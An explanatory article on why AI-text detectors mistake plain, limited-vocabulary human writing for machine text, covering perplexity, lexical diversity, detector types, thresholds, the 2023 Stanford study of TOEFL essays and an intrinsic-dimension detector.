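# Why AI-text detectors mistake human writing with a limited vocabulary for machine text

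## How detectors score a text and why plain wording can look machine-made

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Universities and journals adopted detectors after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly to catch people who submit machine text as their own. A typical detector analyzes the finished text without drafts or any record of how the writer worked. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it can't point to a page the student copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector returns a label and a score, and that people often mistake the score for a degree of certainty.

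Detectors sometimes label human writing as machine-generated. Since 2023, researchers have suspected that this is most likely to happen to people who write with a small, plain vocabulary, especially those writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, adds technical authors, whose fields encourage standard phrasing, and careful stylists who cut anything odd. Whether vocabulary is the cause depends on what a detector measures.

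### Tokens, surprise and perplexity

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022), "sparrow" may be split into "sp" and "arrow". At each point in a text, the model gives every possible token a probability of coming next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", and all other tokens share the remaining 0.28. A chatbot writes by picking a token from such a list, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A detector can run a language model on an existing text and look up the probability of each token the author used.

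The surprise of a token (the technical word is surprisal) is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 carries 2, and one with probability 1/64 carries 6. The entropy of a text is the average surprise over its N tokens, and its perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy:

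$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{H}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had faced eight equally likely tokens at every step. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) uses entropy because its values roughly follow a bell curve. Perplexity rises whenever entropy does, so both rank texts in the same order. Some papers calculate entropy with natural logarithms and perplexity as a power of e instead of 2, which gives smaller entropies but the same perplexity.

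This example treats each word of "She ate warm soup" as one token and uses invented probabilities. It then replaces "soup" with a rarer word.

| Text | Probabilities | Surprise in bits | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate warm soup | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| She ate warm borscht | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/64 | 1, 2, 1, 6 | 2.5 | 5.66 |

A detector that labels any text with a perplexity below 4 as machine-generated would classify the soup sentence as machine-written and the borscht sentence as human-written, though the same person may have written both. The effect is extreme because the sentences are only four words long. In an essay of 300 tokens, replacing "soup" with "borscht" once adds about 0.013 bits to the average and raises the perplexity by less than 1%. Vocabulary can still change the score of a long text, because a writer's habits affect every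 sentence.

The probabilities come from a reference model, and a different reference model would give different figures. When *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) compared three models on 225 Spanish nouns, their surprise values correlated at only about 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used reference models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, which are small and old by current standards, and still found that machine text had systematically lower perplexity than human text. Perplexity alone gave an AUROC of about 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

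*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the gap arises because models lean towards statistically likely tokens, while people choose words for what they mean to say. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of machine authorship, but human writing can have it too.

### Measuring how varied a vocabulary is

Lexical diversity is how varied the words in a text are. The traditional measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the pieces a language model uses. "The dog saw the dog" has five words, three of them different, so its ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

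The ratio is a poor way to compare texts of unequal length. It starts at 1 and falls as a text gets longer, because the writer keeps repeating words like "the" and "of" while new words appear more and more slowly. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, counted the words in the first US presidential debate of 2016. Hillary Clinton spoke 6,328 words, of which 1,398 were different, a ratio of 0.22. By that measure, her vocabulary was far poorer than that of the sentence about the dog. Donald Trump spoke 8,402 words, of which 1,273 were different, a ratio of 0.15. The comparison between the two candidates is valid only because Trump used fewer different words while speaking for longer.

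*Words by the tail*, a study of scholarly titles, reports that only comparing samples of a fixed size has solved this problem. Corrections that use square roots or logarithms do not solve it. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) gets fixed-size samples from a sliding window. *Lexical Diversity, Lexical Sophistication, and Predictability for Speech in Multiple Listening Conditions* (Baese-Berk, Drake and colleagues, 2021) used a window of 50 words, which means calculating the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averaging the results.

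The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, turns the problem round and counts how many words it takes, on average, for the ratio to fall to 0.72. A program runs through the text forwards and then backwards, starting afresh each time the ratio reaches that level, and averages the two passes:

$$\text{MTLD} = \frac{N/a + N/b}{2}$$

Here N is the number of words, and a and b count how often the ratio fell to 0.72 on the forward and backward passes. A 600-word essay with 10 falls forwards and 12 backwards scores (60 + 50)/2 = 55. A higher score means a more varied vocabulary. Very short texts give erratic values, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applied the measure to simulated patients' conversations, left out conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens.

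### Common words, repeated words and stock phrases

People who call a vocabulary poor may mean that its words are common, and common words tend to be easier to predict. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual model the words "The soup was seasoned with" and measured the surprisal of possible next words, which is higher for words that are harder to predict. It was 2.96 for "salt" and 8.58 for "coriander", though both fit the sentence. That gap of 5.6 is close to the gap based on how often the two words are used, which is 5.5 on the same scale in a standard word-frequency database.

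A word's rarity and its surprise are less closely linked than that one pair suggests. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) examined 15,155 metaphorical words in context and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.61 between the two measures across eight sizes of one model family. The correlation was weaker in larger models, so a detector with a large reference model may penalise common words less than one that runs on GPT-2.

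A vocabulary can also be limited because the writer keeps using the same words, common or not. "Photosynthesis" is rare in English at large, but in a biology essay that has already used it four times, a fifth use adds few bits of surprisal. *Dual Mechanism Priming Effects in Hindi Word Order* (2022) describes an older type of model that kept track of recent words and raised their probability, because texts tend to reuse them. Current models don't need a separate mechanism for this because they compute every probability from the text so far. The type-token ratio, MATTR and MTLD measure repetition.

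Stock phrases also make text predictable. After "on the other", the word "hand" is close to certain, so nearly all the surprise in the phrase comes from its opening words. A diversity measure will miss this because a phrase can be predictable without repeating any word. Baese-Berk and colleagues measure diversity separately from lexical sophistication, which covers the frequency of single words, word pairs and word triples. It is less certain how much set phrases add to the confusion between human and machine prose. Schnell names conventional phrases and standard transitions as likely contributors, but adds that this is an empirical question that the mathematics cannot settle.

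For these reasons, low diversity and low perplexity often occur together, but they are separate properties. Shuffling "the dog saw the dog" into "dog the the saw dog" leaves the type-token ratio at 0.6 but raises the perplexity sharply. "Once upon a time" has the maximum ratio of 1, yet it is highly predictable.

Real texts show the same split. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured 200 samples from M4, a benchmark collection of human and machine writing. Under GPT-2, the machine texts had an average perplexity of 30.2, compared with 40.0 for the human texts. The machine texts also shrank less under gzip, a compression program that exploits repetition, to 0.587 of their original size compared with 0.541 for the human texts. Short files compress badly, so a difference in length could explain part of the compression gap. Taken at face value,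 the results show that the machine text was both more predictable and less repetitive, which Creanga and Dinu attribute to safe choices at each step from a wide overall vocabulary. A person who repeats a few plain words would then have low perplexity, like a machine, but less diverse wording.

### Three families of detector

Token-statistics detectors apply a threshold to a raw measure of predictability. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the tokens, which is the entropy defined above with its sign reversed. Log-rank uses each token's place in the model's list, so that after "President" the token "Joe" has rank 1 and "Donald" rank 3. This family also includes a detector called "Entropy", which differs from the entropy defined above because it averages how uncertain the model was before each token, regardless of which token followed. In tests by Bao and colleagues on text from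 five older models, with each model scoring its own output, this detector had an AUROC of 0.50, against 0.87 for log-likelihood and 0.90 for log-rank. In theory, this family poses the greatest risk to a plain writer, because the likelihood and rank scores are not adjusted for topics or genres that would make anyone's prose predictable.

Normalised zero-shot detectors compare a text's predictability with a baseline, and they need no training on labelled texts. (Token-statistics detectors need none either, and many papers call both groups zero-shot.) Fast-DetectGPT, the method of Bao and colleagues, samples alternative tokens at every position and computes

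$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, μ the average for the alternatives and σ their spread. Machine texts typically came out around 3 and human texts near 0, and the AUROC in the same tests was 0.99. The baseline ought to help a writer who leans on stock phrases. If "hand" has a probability of 0.99 after "on the other", it carries 0.01 bits of surprise and drags a raw average down. But the expected surprise at that position was only about 0.08 bits, so the difference from the baseline is next to nothing. Someone who picks the likeliest word where a dozen would have served gets no such relief. Binoculars, another member of the family, compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same tokens, as Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, describe it.

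Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from machine writing using texts labeled as one or the other. The developer adds an output layer to an existing language model such as RoBERTa, then trains the combined model to predict the labels. Baidya and colleagues trained five such classifiers on human and machine answers of similar length, because machine answers are usually longer and a classifier could otherwise learn to tell them apart by length. The classifiers' AUROC was at least 0.994 on familiar kinds of text and lower on unfamiliar ones.

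It is hard to establish what such a classifier has learned. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, checked 80 linguistic features against changes in accuracy. They found that some features, such as passive voice, mattered strongly in particular settings, but none mattered in all of them. A trained classifier can learn a bias against plain prose from its training examples, even though it doesn't compute perplexity.

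### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Someone has to choose a threshold for every type of detector, the score beyond which it labels a text machine-generated. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels machine-generated, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts mislabeled this way. A miss is a machine-generated text that the detector labels human-written.

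Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, sometimes brutally. Creanga and Dinu tested a RoBERTa classifier that scores texts from 0 to 1. At the default threshold of 0.5 it caught 98.5% of machine texts and also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. At 0.9999 the false positives vanished, and it caught 1.2% of the machine texts. Schnell gives the general limit. For equal numbers of human and machine texts, the lowest average error that any detector can reach is

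$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation, runs from 0 when people and machines produce every text with equal probability to 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.8 the best possible detector is wrong 10% of the time. Better software can approach that limit but cannot pass it, though a longer text may contain more evidence and so lower the limit itself.

The choice of threshold also makes published false positive rates hard to compare. Park and colleagues converted the scores of 13 detectors to a common scale and set the threshold at 0.5 for all of them. For log-likelihood, that corresponds to an average of −5 per token, which is a perplexity of 148 if the logarithms are natural, as they usually are in such software. The human texts that Creanga and Dinu measured had an average perplexity of 40. A threshold of 148 therefore classifies almost any ordinary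 English prose as machine-written, and the resulting false positive rate depends more on the threshold than on the writers.

The false positive rate also differs from the chance that a given accusation is wrong, which depends on how many of the essays are machine-made. In an example from Schnell, a detector catches 95% of machine essays and has a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 essays of which 1% are machine-made, it flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged essays are human-written. If half of the essays are machine-made, only one in twenty flagged essays is human-written.

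### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a limited vocabulary makes a text predictable, and that detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine authorship. Either step can fail. Al Ali and colleagues note that grammar mistakes raise perplexity, and this may offset the reduction from simple words. A detector may also respond to something other than predictability. If it responds to formality, for instance, polished writing is more likely to be flagged than plain writing. Finding that flagged texts have low perplexity supports the hypothesis only partly, because topic and genre also affect perplexity. A stronger test is to change a text's wording while keeping its author and content the same, and see whether the detector's verdict changes.

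## The 2023 test on essays by learners of English

Most research on detectors and second-language writers starts from a short study, *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul, Yining Mao, Eric Wu and James Zou of Stanford University. "GPT detectors" is their term for AI-text detectors. They released the study in April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT came out, and the journal *Patterns* published a version in July. The publisher, Cell Press, called it a peer-reviewed opinion paper in its press release, *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*.

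### Seven detectors and 179 essays

Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors that anyone could use online in March 2023. Six were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. OpenAI built the seventh in 2019 to recognize the output of GPT-2, a much weaker model than the one behind ChatGPT.

The 91 learners' essays came from a Chinese educational forum. All were written for the TOEFL, an English test that many foreign applicants to American universities take. None was later than 2020, so ChatGPT can't have written them. For comparison, the team used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old. These came from ASAP, a collection that the Hewlett Foundation released in 2012 for a contest in automatic essay grading.

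Since people wrote all 179 essays, every machine label was a false positive. The average false positive rate across the seven detectors was 61.22% for the TOEFL essays and 5.19% for the American eighth-graders' essays (61.3% and 5.1% in the journal version). The detectors produced 637 labels for the 91 TOEFL essays, and about 390 were wrong, compared with about 32 of 616 for the eighth-graders' essays. Even the detector that did best on the TOEFL essays flagged 48% of them, according to Al Ali and colleagues.

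*Prediction Data from GPT Detectors* (Couch, 2023), which documents the released scores, labels any text scoring above 0.5 as machine-written and describes these labels as uncalibrated. A stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap between the two groups, but the same threshold applied to both, so it alone can't explain why one group fared so much worse.

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research* quotes the original wording of the second figure, "at least one detector flagged 97.8% of TOEFL essays", which is easily misread as saying that a single detector flagged nearly all of them. The Guardian's *Programs to detect AI discriminate against non-native English speakers, shows study* (2023) and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025)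 both make this mistake. An article from Stanford's AI institute, *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), correctly reports that each of the 89 essays was flagged by one or more of the seven detectors.

All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays as machine-written. If each detector had made its mistakes independently of the others, an average error rate of 61% would lead all seven to flag the same essay about three times at most. The detectors were therefore probably responding to something in the essays themselves. They disagreed widely on the 71 essays that some but not all of them flagged, with an average of 3.7 of the seven detectors flagging each one.

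To find out what set the 18 essays apart, Liang and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The unanimously flagged essays had lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which fits the second half of the hypothesis, that detectors treat predictable text as machine text. But this evidence is not fully independent of the detectors, because most of them were built on GPT-2 and so tend to flag text that is predictable by GPT-2's measure.

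The finding also doesn't explain why those essays were predictable. Zou told Stanford HAI that perplexity "correlates with the sophistication of the writing", and that learners naturally trail native speakers in this. The same article lists lexical diversity and grammatical complexity among "common perplexity measures", though neither measures perplexity. Practice essays for an exam could also be predictable because they answer familiar questions in a familiar format, or because their writers have memorized the same openings and transitions. Liang and colleagues needed an experiment that changed the wording of the essays but otherwise left them the same.

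### Rewriting the essays

The team ran two experiments in which ChatGPT (the version of 14 March 2023, based on GPT-3.5) rewrote the essays. They gave it the instruction "Enhance the word choices to sound more like that of a native speaker" for the TOEFL essays and "Simplify word choices as of written by a non-native speaker" for the American essays. They then tested the new versions with the same seven detectors.

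| Essays | Change | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 TOEFL essays | Richer word choice | 61.22% | 11.77% |
| 88 US eighth-grade essays | Simpler word choice | 5.19% | 56.65% |

The number of verdicts that flagged TOEFL essays as machine-written fell from about 390 to 75, while the number that flagged American essays rose from about 32 to 349. The Guardian overstated the result when it reported that the detectors accepted all the enriched essays as human. The study's causal claim is based on these two experiments. Each essay is compared with a reworded version of itself, so the writer's age, country and topic can't explain the change in its score.

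ChatGPT did the rewriting, so the second column of flags is for text that a machine had at least partly written. This affects the two experiments differently. If ChatGPT leaves traces in whatever it rewrites, such as its sentence rhythm or choice of connecting words, and detectors pick up on them, those traces would push the TOEFL essays towards a machine label. Yet the rate of flags fell by about 49 percentage points, so the change in wording must have outweighed any such traces. The first experiment's result therefore still holds and is arguably stronger.

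The second experiment is weaker evidence. Simpler words and the traces of ChatGPT would both raise the rate, and the figure of 56.65% doesn't separate their effects. Spelling could also have affected the result. A copy of the ASAP essays on Hugging Face includes "Hes" and "shes" without apostrophes, and placeholders such as "@CAPS1" and "@MONTH1" where the original words have been masked. Strings like these raise perplexity and so make a text look more human. Liang and colleagues do not mention whether they removed the placeholders. ChatGPT tends to correct spelling when it rewrites a passage, even if the instruction covers only the choice of words. Correcting an eighth-grader's misspellings could therefore have made the essay much more likely to be labelled machine text, without any change in how rich its vocabulary was.

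Whether a flag on a simplified essay is an error is also debatable, because the student supplied the ideas but ChatGPT supplied many of the words. A teacher who had banned ChatGPT would probably call the flag correct, and would say a detector was wrong to label an enriched TOEFL essay human. On that view, the first experiment shows how to get machine-edited text past a detector. Liang and colleagues similarly warned that detectors might push learners to use ChatGPT more, to avoid being flagged for their own prose.

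It is harder to tell whether vocabulary itself made the difference. The instruction to ChatGPT mentioned only word choice, but nothing stopped it from changing other parts of the essay. A model asked to make a learner sound native may also join short sentences, replace a stock transition or add an idiom. Each of these changes could raise perplexity without widening the range of single words. Grammar corrections would lower perplexity, so they can't explain why fewer essays were flagged.

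The study left out three tests that would have better isolated the effect of word choice. A person could have replaced individual words with rarer synonyms, leaving the sentences and spelling alone. ChatGPT could have rewritten a control group of essays at the same level of vocabulary, to show how much rewriting contributes by itself. The study could also have used both instructions, to simplify and to enrich, on both groups of essays. The case for word choice would be firmer if simplifying the TOEFL essays raised their already high false-positive rate and enriching the American essays left their low rate unchanged. The enrichment experiment does show that the seven detectors responded strongly to wording in essays whose content was meant to stay the same. Vocabulary is the part of that wording most likely to matter, because it is what the instruction asked ChatGPT to change.

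### Abstracts from a machine-learning conference

Liang and colleagues also looked for the perplexity gap among expert writers, using abstracts of papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were due in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Abstracts from authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than those from authors in English-speaking countries.

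The gap between the two groups of papers remained after the team accounted for reviewers' ratings. They checked this because the groups might have differed in quality, and better papers might have less predictable abstracts. They fitted a straight line that predicted each abstract's log-probability from the paper's ratings, then compared the two groups on the part of the log-probability that the ratings didn't predict.

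This comparison avoids some of the essays' weaknesses. All the authors were adults writing the same kind of text for the same readers, and few of their abstracts would have contained misspellings like a schoolchild's. But an author's location is a rough guide to native language, since many researchers at American universities grew up speaking another language. Such mislabeling usually shrinks the measured gap, so the real one may be larger. Subject matter could widen or narrow the gap. If groups in different countries favor different branches of machine learning, and some branches have more standardized phrasing, the abstracts would differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to the authors' English.

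The statistics also deserve some caution. Liang and colleagues describe using a one-sided paired t-test to compare perplexity between two sets of texts. A paired test suits the same essay before and after rewriting, but abstracts by different authors don't come in pairs, so either the description is imprecise or the test was the wrong one. A one-sided test looks only for a difference in the expected direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The analysis also covers only perplexity, so it shows that the first half of the hypothesis may hold for professional researchers, but not that a detector would flag them.

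### How far the two groups of essays can be compared

The headline figures of 61% and 5% come from essays by two different groups of people, whereas the rewriting experiments compare each essay with a rewritten version of itself. Park and colleagues object that comparisons between groups don't separate the effects of language from those of topic, domain, purpose and the habits of individual authors. These differences are large here, since one group was practicing for an international exam, mostly with university in mind, and the other was in middle school, writing for a different kind of assessment.

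The eighth-graders' results are harder to explain by vocabulary. Thirteen-year-olds don't have large written vocabularies either, so if few and common words were enough to trigger these detectors, they should have flagged a fair number of the children's essays. They flagged hardly any. The learners' vocabulary may have been narrower than the children's. The children's spelling mistakes and loose sentences may also have raised their essays' perplexity enough to offset the plain words. A careful exam candidate who has drilled the rules would write fewer of both. If that explains the difference, the detectors flagged the learners' essays for being both simple and correct, and essays with an equally limited vocabulary but more errors might have passed.

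As a third set of human essays, Liang and colleagues collected 70 real college admission essays, most from a website that publishes successful examples. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports a false positive rate near zero for these essays and presumes that native speakers wrote them. The applicants were older than the eighth-graders, and a published model essay is unlikely to be full of misspellings, so childish errors can't be the whole reason detectors rarely flagged native writers. But an admission essay is a personal story, written to stand out and often revised many times, and it differs from a TOEFL essay in almost every way, including vocabulary. Couch adds that the native label in the released data is coarse, and that some of the writers it covers may not have English as their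 first language.

The most common complaint about the test is its sample size, but this is one of the weaker objections to the central comparison. Even on unfavorable assumptions, chance variation among 91 essays would move an average of 61% by only about 10 percentage points in either direction, far less than the 56-point gap. The results can't be generalized to all learners, though, because the essays came from one forum used by students in one country who were preparing for one exam. A Brazilian engineer or a Nigerian nurse writing English at work might get quite different scores.

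Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven, objects that the TOEFL texts were practice essays of fewer than 150 words. Detectors do score short texts erratically, but erratic scores alone would produce mistakes in both directions. Text length could explain such a one-sided result only if the two groups differed greatly in length.

The reference models may also have been trained on the TOEFL essays, which were on a public forum. A model finds a text easier to predict if the text was in its training data. Al Ali and colleagues suspect this effect in their own measurements, in which Wikipedia articles and online news had lower entropy than other human writing. This explanation is unlikely for GPT-2, because OpenAI trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to by the end of 2017, and those pages probably did not include a Chinese forum for exam practice. The American essays had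 also been available to download since 2012, and the admission essays were on open websites, yet the detectors labeled nearly all of both as human. The explanation remains possible for any detector whose developer used a different model or kept its training data secret.

### What Liang and colleagues concede

Liang and colleagues accept some of these objections. They call the work a pilot study with relatively small samples, and Liang kept that wording in the dissertation two years later. They acknowledge that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2 and that a detector built on a newer model might behave differently. They also say they looked mainly at perplexity-based detectors and trained classifiers, which leaves out other methods. Their list of limitations omits the differences in age and task between the two groups and ChatGPT's role in the rewriting.

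The test's reliance on GPT-2 matters for both the perplexity gap and the detectors' verdicts, and later evidence differs for the two. Al Ali and colleagues still found a gap when they measured the same essays with Llama 3.2 1B, a model five years newer, so the gap isn't specific to GPT-2. Average entropy was 2.5 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.44. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen TOEFL essay would be more predictable than a randomly chosen American one about four times in five.

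The detectors' verdicts have changed much more. Al Ali and colleagues tried a newer commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and gave scores that had almost no relation to entropy. GPTZero, one of the seven companies in the original test, reported in November 2026 that version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of the 91 essays. The company argues that the Stanford results describe the detectors of early 2023 and should be kept separate from results for later ones.

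That reading of the dates is fair, and it counts against the study's broadest claim. According to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), Liang and colleagues concluded that the design of many detectors "inherently discriminates against non-native authors". Testing seven products in one month could show that those products discriminated, but not that the discrimination was inherent. A perfect score on these essays is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Liang and colleagues put the 91 texts and their code on GitHub. For more than three years, any developer has been able to download the texts and adjust a detector until it produced no false positives on them.

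## A detector based on the geometry of word embeddings and the human texts it got wrong

Most of the seven detectors in the Stanford test relied on GPT-2 and, directly or indirectly, on how predictable a text is, so their errors can't show whether a detector using some other measure would also penalize a limited vocabulary. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a detector that measures the shape a text's tokens form inside a language model, without computing perplexity. On the TOEFL essays from the Stanford test, it wrongly flagged about half as many essays as two rival detectors did, but still roughly one in four.

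### From tokens to a dimension

The detector first runs the text through RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. These numbers are coordinates, so each token becomes a point in 768-dimensional space, and a text of 300 tokens becomes a cloud of 300 points. A token's embedding also depends on its context, so "bank" has different coordinates in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

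The cloud doesn't spread out in all 768 directions. A wire coiled through a room takes up three-dimensional space, but an ant on the wire can only go forwards or backwards, so the wire itself has one dimension. Similarly, the intrinsic dimension of a text is the number of independent directions in which its points vary. An estimate of it doesn't have to be a whole number.

To estimate it, the detector joins the points with a minimal spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects them all. It then checks how fast the total length of the tree grows as it includes more points. If the points lie along a wire, extra points only divide the same length into smaller pieces, and the total hardly changes. If they are scattered over a flat sheet, four times as many points give a tree about twice as long. In general, for n points in d dimensions, the length L follows

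$$\log L \approx k \log n + c, \qquad k = 1 - \frac{1}{d}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

where c is a constant. The program picks eight sample sizes, from 40 tokens up to the whole text, draws seven random samples at each size and takes the median tree length. It fits a straight line to the logarithms, and the slope of that line is k. It does all this three times and averages the slopes.

A slope of 0.889 gives a dimension of about 9, roughly the average that Tulchinskii and colleagues report for human text. A slope of 0.867 gives about 7.5, roughly their average for machine text. Doubling the number of points makes the tree 1.85 times as long in the first case and 1.82 times as long in the second, so a small error in the slope can change whether the detector labels a text as human or machine.

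### Repeated words and a narrow topic

A limited vocabulary may lower the dimension because repeated words produce points that lie close together. If an essay uses the word "problem" six times, the six points will be near one another but won't coincide, since the contexts differ. A small sample of tokens will probably include at most one of them, while a large sample will include several, and each extra one adds only a short link to the tree. The tree's length therefore grows more slowly with sample size, which means a lower slope and a lower dimension. A narrow topic could have a similar effect if it leaves fewer directions in which the tokens can differ.

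The 2023 experiments support this only at the extremes. A text made of one token repeated 512 times had the lowest dimension, and 512 random tokens had the highest. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, examined ordinary texts. With RoBERTa, the dimension correlated at 0.71 with a moving-average type-token ratio and at −0.61 with the share of content words that recur. The correlations were weaker with Gemma, a newer model, at 0.47 and −0.36. Tokens also tended to be closer to their nearest neighbor when that neighbor was another copy of the same token, which fits the explanation about short links, though only indirectly.

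The same study comes close to a proper test of the hypothesis. It used 189 texts, each in three versions for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. The average dimension was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones, and the elementary versions had a less varied vocabulary and more repetition. Topic can't explain the difference, because the versions share their content. Sentence structure is an unlikely explanation too, because Pedashenko and colleagues found that syntax had little connection with dimension in well-formed text.

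The dimension also measures something different from perplexity. Once text length was accounted for, it had almost no correlation with the average surprise of the tokens. Surprise depends on how a model converts each embedding into probabilities for the next word, whereas dimension depends only on the positions of the embeddings relative to one another. A limited vocabulary can therefore hurt a writer's score through the dimension, even when grammar mistakes or odd phrasing keep the perplexity high.

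Genre had a stronger effect than the reader's level. Scientific and technical texts averaged between 7.5 and 8, while essays, forum posts and fiction averaged between 9 and 10.5. Even the elementary versions scored higher than research papers. Pedashenko and colleagues attribute this to scientists' repeated use of the same terms. A paper by a biologist with a large vocabulary may therefore be more likely to be mistaken for machine text than a beginner's story. The difference between genres contradicts the 2023 claim that human text has a stable dimension across genres, which was based on three genres, none of them scientific papers.

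### How many human texts score low

Even the three genres in the 2023 paper overlap a good deal with machine text. Tulchinskii and colleagues report an average and a standard deviation for each genre. The last column of the table shows how much human writing would fall below an illustrative threshold of 8.25, the midpoint between 9 and 7.5, if the scores followed bell curves.

| Human texts | Average dimension | Standard deviation | Share below 8.25 |
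|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 9.491 | 1.010 | 11% |
| Answers on Stack Exchange | 9.594 | 1.29 | 15% |
| Fiction from Reddit | 9.212 | 1.288 | 23% |

For fiction, the threshold of 8.25 is about 0.75 standard deviations below the average for human stories ((9.212 − 8.25)/1.288). If the scores follow a bell curve, about 23% of the human stories would fall below the threshold and be classified as machine-made.

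Lowering the threshold to protect these writers makes the detector miss more machine text. When Tulchinskii and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of only 1%, their detector caught just 40% of GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia articles. That was still a good result for 2023, since OpenAI's detector caught 30% and GPTZero 7.1%.

### Four misclassified texts

In an appendix, Tulchinskii and colleagues show the most extreme errors, two human texts with very low dimensions and two machine texts with very high ones. One human text, with a dimension of 5.59, is a single sentence about a road in New Jersey. The other, at 5.82, is a long passage about the historic districts and government of Meridian, Mississippi. The machine texts are a comment on a Rhodesian air raid, at 31.06, and a note on rainfall and drought at the Maya city of Tikal, at 20.89. Both are listed under text-davinci-003,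 a GPT-3.5 model, in the table of examples, but are attributed to ChatGPT in the sentence that introduces them.

Tulchinskii and colleagues noticed that most of the lowest-scoring human texts contained many addresses, place names or other proper nouns, while some were ordinary but very short. They suggest that an unusual number of rare tokens or numerals may cause the low scores, and that the estimate is less accurate for short texts. The highest-scoring machine texts were also often short. The researchers present these ideas as a first impression and leave a fuller analysis to later work. They don't count how many errors fit each description, or check how often the same features occur in texts that the detector classified correctly.

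The explanation based on names is doubtful. Both machine texts also contain names, and the one about Tikal gives the rainfall in millimeters and inches, yet both have extremely high dimensions. Rare tokens alone don't seem to lower the dimension either, since a string of random tokens, most of them rare, had the highest dimension of all.

Repetition better explains why the detector got the Meridian passage wrong. The passage is largely a list, in which "Historic District" appears a dozen times and "roughly bounded by" eight times. A list of districts has to repeat the same few words even when the writer knows plenty of others, and the detector can't distinguish this repetition from a small vocabulary.

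The sentence about the road needs another explanation, because its 34 words include 29 different ones. The most likely explanation is its length. For a text of 50 tokens, the program's sample sizes run only from 40 to 50, so it estimates the slope from a very narrow range. Over that range, a tree with a dimension of 9 grows by 21.9%. Growth of 20.1% would give a dimension of 5.59, and growth of 24.1% would give 31.06. A few points that happen to lie close together or far apart can make that much difference. The machine texts have only 46 and 51 words, and Tulchinskii and colleagues scored them without the extra runs they normally use to correct outliers.

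In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in the 2023 data using embeddings from a Llama model instead of RoBERTa. The dimensions of the human stories, which averaged 153 tokens, had a standard deviation of 1.49, compared with 1.01 for human Wikipedia texts, which averaged 461 tokens. Because so many of the human stories had low scores, a threshold that flagged only 5% of them caught 8.8% of GPT-3.5's stories.

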